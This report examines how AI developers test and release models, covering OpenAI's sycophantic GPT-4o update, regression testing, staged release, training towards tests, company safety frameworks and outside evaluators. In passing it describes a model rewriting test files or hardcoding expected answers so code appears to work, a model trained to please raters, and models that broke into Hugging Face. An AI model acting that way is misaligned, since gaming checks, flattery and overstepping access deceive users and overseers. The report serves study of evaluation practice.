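- **Stored test questions.** Results generally looked good, including on behaviour. None of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.
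- **Safety tests.** Those that could block a release dealt mainly with malicious users seeking help to cause harm. Tests of deception and made-up answers mostly tracked progress and did not block releases directly.
- **A trial with users.** OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of people and compared their reactions with those to the old one. They seemed to like it.
- **Expert testers.** Experienced staff talked to the model at length. None explicitly reported sycophancy, but some disliked its change of tone and style, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

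The trial with users was badly suited to finding this fault. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had used the same kind of rating as a reward when training the update. A model that has learned to please raters should do well in the trial whether or not its answers are good for them.

OpenAI had favourable numbers and released the update despite the unease of a few experts. It later called this the wrong decision. By Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring, it saw that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid creating new faults.

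OpenAI then changed its release process. It promised that deception, made-up answers, unreliability and personality problems could block a release, even when staff could not measure them exactly and users liked the model. It added tests for sycophancy and planned an early trial for users who volunteered to give feedback. It also promised to announce small updates and list their known limitations, because it had concluded that no release is really small. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026, it cited behavioural faults, which is consistent with the first promise.

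### Regression tests for language models

An ordinary regression test compares a program's output with a stored correct output. A language model can word a good answer in many ways, so testers check for a property instead, such as whether the answer withholds a dangerous dose. They also run each prompt several times and compare how often the old and new versions fail, because a single answer may differ by chance.

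Zhou recommends sets of tests for each risk, including questions with agreed answers, attempts to extract private data, and known attacks. They should be run whenever the assistant's behaviour could change. If a company rents its model, this may happen even when none of its staff have touched the code, because the developer may release a new version or a colleague may update the documents that the assistant searches. Zhou's framework is a proposal based on one product, and Zhou gives no measurements of how many faults such tests catch.

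The medical assistant described earlier gave a dangerous dose in nine of 200 simulated conversations. After a fix, the company should repeat those nine conversations with every later version. It should also add conversations with parents whose children have swallowed tablets, in case the fix made the assistant refuse people who urgently need help. If engineers used the nine conversations to design the fix, a pass shows only that those particular failures are gone, so the company needs new conversations to estimate how often the assistant still gives a dangerous dose.

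### Staged release and rollback

Regression tests cover only faults that somebody has already imagined. To find others, a developer can release a new version to a few people first. The safeguards listed in the Code include limiting access to vetted users and widening it gradually as monitoring shows what happens.

Suppose an assistant has ten million conversations a day and a new version does something dangerous in one of every 100,000. If everyone gets the new version at once, it will cause about 100 dangerous conversations on the first day. If 1% of users get it, it will cause about one a day, and there is about a 5% chance that none occurs in the first three days. The developer avoids most of the harm but has to wait longer for evidence, and it still has to notice the dangerous conversations. GPT-4o's trial was a staged release, and it failed because OpenAI was watching the wrong signals.

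To be able to roll back a model, the developer has to keep the old weights and the system prompt, filters and tool settings that evaluators tested with them. If the old weights run with new tools, evaluators may never have tested that combination. A rollback also cannot undo what has already happened, such as a user stopping a medicine on the model's advice.

None of this works once a developer has published a model's weights. The developer can delete the file and change the licence, but people who have downloaded the weights can keep running, copying and sharing them. They don't have to accept a corrected system prompt or a new filter, and they can fine-tune the model until it stops refusing. The Code's duty to protect a model's weights from theft therefore ends when the developer publishes them. The European Commission gives waiting to publish weights as an example of staged access. Waiting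 gives the developer time to find faults in a hosted version while it can still withdraw it. Evaluators also need to attack an open model by fine-tuning it before release, and to allow for better ways of drawing out its abilities that others may discover later.

### Training until the test passes

A team that keeps training a model until it passes a known test may remove the behaviour that the test detects without removing its cause, and the test can then no longer show whether the cause remains. For example, suppose evaluators find that a model rewrites test files to make its code appear to work. Engineers train it on many such tasks, penalising every change to a test file, and the model stops. It may have learned to report failures honestly, or it may have learned to leave test files alone and put the expected answers into the program instead.

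Training a model towards a test can make a pass much weaker evidence of safety. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all candidate models are safe, and that safe models pass 95% of the time and unsafe ones 5% of the time. A model that passes is then 95% likely to be safe. If training towards the test raises an unsafe model's chance of passing to 70%, a model that passes is only 58% likely to be safe (0.95/(0.95 + 0.70)), although its score looks the same as before.

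As nostalgebraist points out, if a developer uses test results to guide training and releases the model once enough tests pass, the developer is bound to release a model that passes. Dividing the allowed risk among the attempts does not correct for this, because the training itself raises the chance of passing.

The Code also acknowledges this danger. It requires companies to describe the limitations of their safeguards. One limitation the European Commission cites is that training on examples of bad behaviour can make later instances harder to identify. Developers should still fix the faults they find, but they can set aside some of their evidence and not use it for the fixes.

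**Held-out tests** are tests that nobody uses to train the model or to choose between checkpoints. The Code lists keeping test data out of training as one way to show that a result is valid. As a precaution, evaluators can put a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, in their test files so that developers can find those files and remove them from training data. This prevents accidental copying of test data into training data, but it doesn't prevent a team from reading its test results and writing similar training examples.

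Separate teams make that harder. Under the Code, companies may not train on the inputs or outputs of outside evaluators' tests without permission. OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with outside assessors address the same problem by giving the assessors access. ITPro reports that they can get checkpoints, training data and evaluation data, and that Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of alignment after post-training. thezvi quotes Apollo Research's plan to have six people work inside OpenAI for four months. One claim they will examine is that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, and they will see records of how staff intervened in training. Such records can reveal whether a model passed a test after training on something very like it. thezvi welcomes the work but considers it less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive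 had promised. No results are available yet.

**Rotating tests between rounds** limits how long a team can train towards any one test. But a new set may be easier or harder than the old one, so a better score may not mean a better model. Evaluators can also run the previous model on the new set and keep a few old prompts as regression tests.

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 support these remedies indirectly. Cisco's results suggest that a fix could pass a reserved set of single prompts and still fail in conversation, so reserved tests need to differ in form as well as wording. The best attack changed between Chang and colleagues' pretraining runs, which is a reason to search for new attacks after retraining. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* suggests that a team that lowers an overall score through training may miss a behaviour that has become worse.

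None of these experiments trained a model against a safety test and then compared its score on that test with its score on a reserved one. A developer could do this by randomly splitting its tests in half before a round of fixes and showing the engineers only one half. If the model then fails 1% of the tests they saw and 6% of the others, the five-point gap is an estimate of how much of the improvement is limited to the tests they saw.

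## Do companies follow their own evaluation processes, and what makes them?

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. The companies agreed to publish frameworks setting out how they would test for severe risks and manage them. According to the UK government, which secured the agreement jointly with South Korea, they also agreed that in extreme cases they would not develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce. By December 2025, METR counted published frameworks from twelve of the twenty signatories. Its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six without one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). Of the remaining two, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covers on-device AI.

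A company may publish a framework and ignore it, or follow it in ways that outsiders can't check. Most of the evidence is about what companies have written, because that is easiest to grade.

### How independent graders score the companies

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study for the nonprofit SaferAI, graded the text of all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. Each framework gets a score from 0 to 100% on each criterion, and a firm promise earns more than a phrase like "may consider". After the initial scoring, two more researchers checked all the scores for consistency.

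Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33% and Cohere, in last place, 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing promise on every criterion would score 54%, so many of the weak scores can't be blamed on a lack of known methods. The frameworks did best on the part closest to a gate. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% for explaining how the company decides whether to go ahead with development or deployment. They did much worse elsewhere:

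- Nine scored zero on looking for kinds of risk that nobody had listed in advance.
- All scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company will accept in terms that outsiders can check.
- Seven scored zero on internal audit.
- All twelve scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators report without interference.

The benchmark is deliberately demanding, so 34% is less of a failure than it looks. Stelling and colleagues graded only whether a promise was present, so a company could score well for having a threshold even if it was far too high to catch a dangerous model. The study discloses that SaferAI had helped with the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

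The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades what companies do as well as what they write. For the July edition, the institute collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators and sent a survey to nine companies, five of which returned it. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas, and each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

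The index's risk assessment grade covers tests that companies have carried out, so it is a useful comparison with the scores for written policy.

| Company | Written framework, scored by Stelling and colleagues | Index grade for safety frameworks | Index grade for risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C+ |
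| xAI | 16% | D | D- |
| Z.ai | None published | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | None published | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | None published | F | F |
| Mistral | None published | F | F |

All five companies with a framework scored higher on risk assessment than the four without one, but this doesn't show that writing a framework makes a company test more. Close public scrutiny may lead companies to do both, and a company that publishes little will get low marks whether or not it tests. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies tell it, so it has to assume their official reports are truthful.

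The institute also has strong views. Its chair, Max Tegmark, said that AI companies are "sprinting toward a cliff", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). One of the 37 indicators measures opinion more than practice, because it credits a company for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe.

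### Short, missing and disputed tests

Chivers (2025), summarising a Financial Times report in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, wrote that OpenAI had cut its testing time from months to days. The testers' complaints about o3 and OpenAI's reply that automation had saved time can both be true. Software can run a set of 5,000 questions in an afternoon, but a study of whether novices can follow a laboratory procedure takes about as long as it did in 2023. OpenAI may also not have broken any of its own rules, since a company can write reports on a model's abilities and safeguards whether it has tested for a few days or six months.

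Outside testers often have little time too. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) tested the model on five tasks over ten business days.

xAI is a clearer case of a company not doing what it said. Its framework included a commitment to share evaluation results, but Stelling and colleagues found that it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, another name for a system card. A draft of the framework from February had set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. In August, xAI published a final version without those thresholds. In several places it had also replaced "would" with "may". Stelling and colleagues point out that such changes may reflect what a company has learned, but xAI gave no reasons that would let an outsider tell.

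Google DeepMind also loosened its framework's wording without clearly explaining why. Version 2.0 named the three councils that might approve a response plan, while version 3.0 mentions only an "appropriate governance function". Version 2.0 also gave doubling the pace of AI research as an example of a dangerous acceleration, but version 3.0 gives no number.

Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reported that the system card for V3.2, released in December 2025, did not mention any safety tests before release. DeepSeek may have run some and kept the results private. It never signed the Seoul commitments, so it broke no promise. The article described the model as probably not capable enough to be dangerous, but objected to DeepSeek publishing the weights. If DeepSeek also published the weights of a later model that turned out to be dangerous, nobody could withdraw it.

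A 2026 dispute about Anthropic shows how hard it can be to tell whether a company has followed its policy, even when it publishes a great deal. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up its own research. Its public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but still less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report. Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just under twofold, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but exceeding twofold seemed plausible to it. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a 1.97-fold acceleration.

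METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models in question were low, and considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in a comment quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. She said that, from her reading of METR's findings and Anthropic's policy, the threshold appeared to have been crossed.

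Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for applying the policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that the exact speed-up was hard to establish. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised a report on where the company stood against its policy. Nobody has shown that Anthropic broke a rule. But the company itself decided whether it had reached the threshold, and the measurement's uncertainty is far larger than the difference between 1.97 and 2.

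### Competition

A company that holds back a model while its rivals release theirs loses customers, and may not make anyone safer if people can get the same abilities elsewhere. This is the reasoning behind OpenAI's clause on rivals, which lets the company adjust its safeguards as long as they stay more protective than the rival's.

Other companies have adopted similar clauses. Stelling and colleagues report that Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely" make an attack possible, and that Google DeepMind's version 3.0 allows decisions to consider how much risk a model adds beyond what competitors have already released. The Frontier Model Forum has argued for these clauses on the grounds that fixed thresholds could put careful developers at a disadvantage.

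Safety standards that are set relative to competitors can decline together. Suppose two developers each promise to stay slightly safer than a careless third. When the third drops a safeguard, the other two may drop one as well. This may happen again each time the third drops another, and both can truthfully say that they have kept their promise. OpenAI has also promised to check that an adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, which would limit the decline if the company applied that check strictly.

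Anthropic's change was larger. Its earlier policies committed it not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm until it had measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, from February 2026, removed the promise to pause even if competitors did not. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Unlike xAI, Anthropic published a long explanation of its change.

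Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, restated part of the case in November. WPXI quotes him calling a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

The index's reviewers were unpersuaded. They found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause, and wrote that such changes had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". They have a point about timing, because a promise to pause matters most when a rival is close behind and managers least want to keep it. Anthropic's new condition releases the company from its promise in exactly that situation. But a promise that a company would abandon under pressure also offers little protection, and Anthropic postponed a training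 run in November 2026 although no rule required it to.

By mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. According to the Future of Life Institute, each would slow or pause only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify. Neither company said what would trigger a pause, what would end it, or who would decide.

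Frequent revisions also make compliance harder to check. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, four of them dated between February and May 2026. Anyone checking whether Anthropic followed its policy must first work out which version applied at the time.

### Legal duties

Laws in Europe and the United States are making some of these voluntary documents mandatory. A developer that signs the EU's Code of Practice must give its framework to the EU's AI Office, and the European Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2026.

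California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that also covers internal deployment. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says both states already require developers to publish a safety framework, system cards and a summary of their test results. The Future of Life Institute lists Illinois's SB 315 among the state laws in force or due to take effect, and gave its reviewers the relevant provisions as background.

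These laws have affected what companies write. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. OpenAI (2026) introduced its governance framework in May to explain how its practices match California's law and the EU's Code.

It is less clear whether the laws change what companies do. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, which gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks. For example, a developer that promises to retest "as appropriate" can hardly break that promise, unlike one that promises to retest after every fourfold increase in computing power. Stelling and colleagues add that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation.

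Companies can also keep their compliance documents separate from their main safety policies. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework, which remains the basis of its approach, includes practices that go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025, which Stelling and colleagues judged less comprehensive than its main policy. If courts apply the fines only to the compliance documents, the more detailed promises will remain voluntary. The maximum fine of $1 million is also small for companies of this size. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026.

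Governments have stronger powers under other laws. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used an export-control directive to order Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its public release, citing national security. The model had already passed Anthropic's own gate. California's lawsuit against OpenAI over its loss-of-control incidents may also produce evidence about internal practice, because courts can compel a company to hand over documents.

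### Incidents, investors and staff

Companies have changed their processes most visibly after something went wrong. OpenAI added sycophancy to its release tests after the GPT-4o update, and moved a safety gate into training after its models broke into Hugging Face. In both cases the incident exposed a specific gap, and the company had to answer to outsiders. But incidents are a poor way to discover a missing test if the harm it would have caught can't be undone.

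Investors push companies both toward and away from following their own safety processes. Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October, disclosed that the company had recently delayed pretraining a new base model for more than a month to protect its weights from theft. Tech Trenches, a blog critical of the company, notes that this disclosure appeared among the risk factors, with a warning that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Listing the delay as a risk shows that Anthropic expects at least some shareholders to dislike it.

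Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day Amodei announced the delay, but this is weak evidence of how investors viewed it. Tech Trenches points out that an index provider was adding the stock to its indexes that same day, which obliged some funds to buy it. The prospectus may matter more because investors could sue over a false statement in it, which gives Anthropic a reason to be accurate about its delays that it doesn't have in a blog post.

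Staff can reveal what regulators and investors don't see. The public learned about the shortened tests of o3 because people involved in the testing talked to a newspaper. Whether others speak up depends partly on how well they are protected. In Stelling and colleagues' study, Anthropic and G42 each scored 90% on this criterion for letting staff report breaches anonymously. OpenAI scored 25% because its framework mentioned a whistleblowing policy but included no commitment against retaliation. The index's reviewers thought Meta's written policy was reasonable, but said the company had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

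### Outside evaluators

Government institutes and independent organisations test some models before release, but mostly because developers let them. Anthropic's 2025 policy, for instance, committed the company to sharing worrying findings about weapons capabilities with AI safety institutes. No framework in Stelling and colleagues' study scored above 25% for giving outsiders a say in how the company designs its evaluations.

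METR's work with Anthropic in 2026 shows how much the value of an outside check depends on its terms:

| | Test of Claude Opus 5.5 before release | Review of the February risk report | Assessment of research speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What METR could see** | The model, through an interface, for ten business days | Five redacted passages, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions | Data on training, computing and unreleased models, and interviews with staff, from 12 August to 29 October |
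| **What METR concluded** | No verdict on whether Anthropic complied with its policy | The report did not adequately support its conclusion | Progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed |
| **What limited the result** | Anthropic could edit METR's summary, which METR then approved | The review came out in May, after the report | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

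The review of the February report shows what an independent reader can add. METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that was too small and too crudely worded to provide much evidence about the overall risk. The table also shows why the claim "an outside group tested the model" can mean very little. METR states that its work on Opus 5.5 was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold and did not assess whether the model had particular alignment properties.

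With much deeper access in the autumn, METR found the acceleration that public data had left in doubt. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR put the speed-up at between 1.3 and 3 times, with about 80% of it probably due to AI. Readers cannot check most of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to achieve it. His concern is reasonable, but the redactions also mean that the public has to trust METR's judgement.

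There is some reason to trust METR. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that it is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it access and free use of their models. But an evaluator that needs a company's permission to continue its work has a reason to stay on good terms with that company. In December 2025, METR, Transluce, RAND and others launched the AI Evaluator Forum, whose first standard sets a baseline for independence, access and transparency. Anthropic has proposed a law that would go further. According to The Decoder, it would require developers to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, and a rating and assignment system would prevent them from choosing the most lenient evaluator.

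Tech Trenches is sceptical of Anthropic's proposals because of a draft bill the company had been promoting in Congress, which leaked in October. The leaked version would have let a federal judge halt a model only over an imminent risk of more than a billion dollars in damage, or of more than 50 people being killed or seriously injured. It would also have overridden state rules on outside evaluation. Two days after the first report of the bill, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would revise the wording on state law.

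Embedded evaluators are meant to solve the problem of access by working inside a company for months with access like an employee's. This lets them examine what happens between releases instead of a single model at a single moment. Anthropic committed to having them in September 2026, and McCandlish describes METR's autumn assessment as separate from that commitment. OpenAI signed its first agreements in November. The arrangement is too new to judge. Much will depend on whether the evaluators can publish findings that the company dislikes, which none of the twelve frameworks guaranteed in 2025.

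### Can anyone verify a delay?

When Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of pretraining from November to January, Tech Trenches asked how anyone outside the company would know. Outsiders had not seen the original date and would not see the run begin, and Anthropic alone would decide when its safety work was good enough. The same objection applies to the company's rule of waiting 14 days before it uses a new model to develop the next one. Anthropic exempts safety research from the rule, decides what counts as safety research, and has not said that anyone will check. Amodei wrote in the same essay that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

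Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic moved something, given the legal risk in the prospectus, and doesn't claim that the company invented the delay. Its criticism is that outsiders can't confirm the dates, the reasons or the standard for starting again.

An embedded evaluator could answer much of this without revealing commercial secrets:

- **Dates.** The company would give the evaluator its training schedule before announcing any change, along with the conditions for starting. The evaluator could later compare the schedule with computing records, since a large pretraining run occupies thousands of chips and is hard to hide from someone who can see how the company uses them.
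- **The 14-day wait.** The company would log every research job that uses the new model. The evaluator could then read a random sample of the jobs labelled as safety research. If 5% of them were really meant to make models more capable, a sample of 60 would include at least one about 95% of the time.
- **Publication.** The evaluator would publish a short statement of whether the company had kept to its dates and conditions, and the company would have no right to edit it. McCandlish's worry about giving rivals a roadmap hardly applies to a yes or a no.

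OpenAI already has some of the necessary records, because its Control Room system gives every research job an identifier. A dishonest company could still train a model on computers the evaluator doesn't know about, though it would need many employees to keep quiet.

It is harder to verify why a company postponed training than when. A company might postpone training because a shipment of chips arrived late, then describe the delay as a safety measure, and its computing records would look the same either way. An evaluator would need to see what the managers wrote to one another when they made the decision.

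## What persuades practitioners to adopt safety evaluation?

When a company promises to test its models, engineers, researchers and product managers have to do the work. Many of them already think testing matters, but whether they do it seems to depend more on their managers' expectations, their tools and their colleagues than on how worried they are.

Most of the evidence comes from studies of "responsible AI", a broad label for work on fairness, privacy, transparency and safety. Researchers have focused mostly on areas such as fairness testing, which checks whether a system treats some groups worse than others, and much less on tests for dangerous capabilities.

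### Concerned staff without time or authority

For *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020), Madaio, Stark and colleagues worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. They held 14 interviews about how teams dealt with unfairness in AI systems. They then ran 27 workshops in which they showed 38 people a draft fairness checklist, asked which items would be hard to carry out, and revised the checklist.

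Many participants cared about fairness, but their teams mostly found problems by chance. One data scientist described engineers happening to spot something odd and talking it over. "I get paid to go fast," another participant said. A third said there was no checkpoint where people were expected to raise concerns, so anyone who did became an "annoying squeaky wheel". Some feared for their careers. One recalled senior staff giving junior designers advice that is easier for senior people to follow, which was to do the ethical thing and not worry about the consequences.

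*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) found much the same in interviews with 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019. Fourteen worked on responsible AI alone, and 11 did it as volunteers on top of their official jobs. In several companies, managers created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models being prepared for deployment. This work usually didn't count in performance reviews. Product teams measured clicks, new users and revenue, none of which increases when a harm is prevented.

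Both studies recruited partly through participants' own contacts, and everyone Rakova and colleagues interviewed already worked on these problems. The studies are good evidence of what hinders committed people, but much weaker evidence of how to persuade someone who is indifferent.

### What has changed since 2020

Responsible AI work has since become more of a profession. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners published up to August 2025. In the early studies, many practitioners had never tested for fairness. From 2023 onwards, many described established procedures, specialist jobs and purpose-built software. One researcher interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, and they thought companies had begun to take AI ethics more seriously. Most other comparisons over time involve different people,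 so part of the change could be due to who took part.

The old obstacles to adoption remain. More than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies gave safety evaluation lower priority than other AI development, and more than 120 found that the people assigned to it often lacked the necessary expertise. These figures count papers, so they don't show how many companies had either problem. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft, and all nine had published studies of the kind they were reviewing.

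Late results are a particular problem for red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who red-teamed generative AI or were closely involved in that work, including several university researchers. They counted 11 cases in which red teaming began only after a team had built the software, and four in which it began just before public release. Fixing a serious problem at that stage required expensive rework.

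On one project, testers of a weather prediction system got in through a back door and paused the sensors that fed it. The fault was in the system's architecture, and the defending team could not fix it. Furious managers ordered the testers to stop. On another project, the testers' boss was hinting by the fifth day that they should let the defenders win. Royce had warned in 1970 that late tests lead to costly redesign, and in these two accounts the cost also gave managers a reason to silence the testers.

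Red teams often lacked **authority** too. On one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers on the defending side, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Junior testers and interns can find a fault, but they are badly placed to insist that a senior engineer delay a launch because of it.

**Unclear standards** make it hard to know when an evaluation is finished. Deng and colleagues describe a study in which practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software package without understanding what each one meant, then picked results to argue that a model was fair. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026) argues that a team needs a separate justification for every step between identifying a risk and making a decision. For example, a result for a model may not hold once a product gives the model new tools and permissions. This argument is based on practitioners'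 experience, not on systematic data.

A team may get a clear evaluation result and still not know what to do next. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), a study of how 19 practitioners evaluated products built on language models in early 2025, found similar difficulties in startups and Fortune 500 companies. It attributes them more to the current state of the technology than to any one kind of organisation. But the participants described their own practices, and many may already have been interested in evaluation.

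### How Microsoft required security work

Software security is the closest precedent for safety evaluation, because success in both means that harm does not occur. A flaw introduced in 1991 into the X server, part of a widely used system for displaying windows on a screen, remained until 2014, even though free tools that could have found it had existed for years.

Microsoft dealt with the problem of adoption by making security work compulsory. In 2002, Bill Gates told staff to put security ahead of new features, and in 2004 the company made its Security Development Lifecycle mandatory for products that faced significant security risks. The process added security tasks to each stage of development, including training, a search for likely attacks during design, and automatic checks of the code. A product had to pass a final security review before release. If the security adviser and the product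 team could not agree, the adviser could withhold approval, and the team had to fix the problems or take the dispute to senior executives.

Microsoft counted 119 vulnerabilities disclosed in the first year of Windows XP and 66 in the first year of Windows Vista, the first version of Windows to go through the whole process. This 45% fall is consistent with the process having worked, but Microsoft had no comparable product that skipped it, and the number of flaws disclosed also depends on how many people are looking. The review is still a useful model for AI developers because it gave security staff the power to delay a release, although executives could overrule them.

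### Which developers use security tools?

Security researchers have also studied individual programmers' choices. *Quantifying Developers' Adoption of Security Tools* (Witschey, Zielinska and colleagues, 2015) reports a survey based on earlier interviews with 42 professional developers. Respondents used a five-point scale to rate their agreement with statements about their work, and reported how often they used tools that look for security flaws.

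The first round of the survey went to staff at 14 companies, where 130 of 194 respondents never or almost never used security tools. To reach more users, Witschey and colleagues sent a shorter version to five mailing lists for people who use these tools. They discarded 313 responses completed in under five minutes, many apparently submitted by automated programs, and kept 61.

The table pairs each of six ways of persuading people with the closest survey statement. An odds ratio is how many times higher the odds of using the tools are with each step up the scale, such as from "neutral" to "agree". If a developer has a 20% chance of using them, one step up would raise that chance to about 53% with a ratio of 4.46, or about 27% with a ratio of 1.46. The last column comes from a model fitted to all the statements together, with those that added little removed.

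| Means of persuasion | Closest statement in the survey | Odds ratio alone | Odds ratio in the combined model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respected colleagues | I have seen what others do with security tools | 4.46 | 3.69 |
| A mandate | My superiors expect me to use them | 4.37 | Discarded |
| A business argument | They are cost-effective | 3.95 | Discarded |
| Tests built into existing tools | They check my software when it is built or tested | 2.97 | 2.67 |
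| A moral argument | Insecure software would cause problems for customers and users | 1.46 | Discarded |
| A vivid failure | None | – | – |

These figures don't prove that any of the methods causes people to use the tools. A developer who already uses a tool has more reason to notice colleagues using it. Nearly half of the people counted as users came from the mailing lists, so the survey partly compares enthusiasts with ordinary company staff. The result for built-in tests is almost circular, because anyone whose code a tool checked automatically could count as a user. The gap between 4.46 and 4.37 is too small to rank colleagues above managers.

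Developers who believed that security mattered were only slightly more likely to use the tools, so a campaign to make them care more would probably achieve little by itself. Believing that the tools made their own work easier was more strongly associated with using them, with a ratio of 3.62, and it stayed in the combined model at 2.91.

### Comparing the means of persuasion

**A mandate** has the most consistent evidence behind it. In the earlier security interviews, everyone whose employer required the tools reported using them. One of Madaio and colleagues' participants explained that good intentions were not enough because teams always have more priorities than time and first drop tasks outside the official process. Another described the effect as "magic" when a chief technology officer told staff to think about ethics. A mandate still has to come with time and staff. Deng and colleagues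 describe organisations in finance, healthcare and human resources that formally required fairness testing but rarely provided the people or expertise to do it.

**Built-in tests** don't rely on practitioners remembering or volunteering to run them. Participants in Madaio and colleagues' study wanted the checklist to fit moments when their teams already paused. General-purpose checklists can be too vague to use, and *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, by Madaio, Chen and colleagues, examines how practitioners adapt one. According to Deng and colleagues, practitioners in that later study changed the items and worked them into their existing tools, whereas teams in earlier research had rarely used such checklists day to day.

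Automated tests only help if people trust them. In Ren and colleagues' main set of interviews, 11 of the 15 red teamers had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the ones available, which participants called inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. Engineers may learn to ignore a test that often raises false alarms.

**Colleagues** can show that a tool works on problems like one's own. Emerson Murphy-Hill, who led the security research, argues in Dark Reading's *What Drives A Developer To Use Security Tools* that seeing a workmate use a tool is a better testimonial than an outside recommendation. For example, a participant in Ren and colleagues' study needed large amounts of convincing misinformation to test a model, and found that ChatGPT could turn one false story into many versions. He showed his team, and they all adopted the method. This kind of persuasion takes little effort,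 but someone has to work out a good method first.

**A vivid failure** gets attention quickly. Rakova and colleagues found that disastrous press coverage was among the most common reasons for organisations to act. Some practitioners raised the threat in meetings by asking what would happen if ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, found out. One sent screenshots of a system's bad results to influential colleagues, which causes some of the same alarm before anyone outside has been harmed. But people may then aim to avoid embarrassment instead of harm. In one study that Deng and colleagues cite, practitioners were told to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" and not to look for harmful biases.

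**A business argument** works best when the company would bear the cost of a failure. Practitioners told Rakova and colleagues that they defended their work by arguing that problems are much cheaper to fix before launch than after. But the same reasoning can favour less testing, depending on competition and the law. An engineer at an e-commerce platform told Ren and colleagues that being the safest company would make the experience worse for customers. She said regulators were unlikely to single her company out, so it would "aim to be the second least" compliant.

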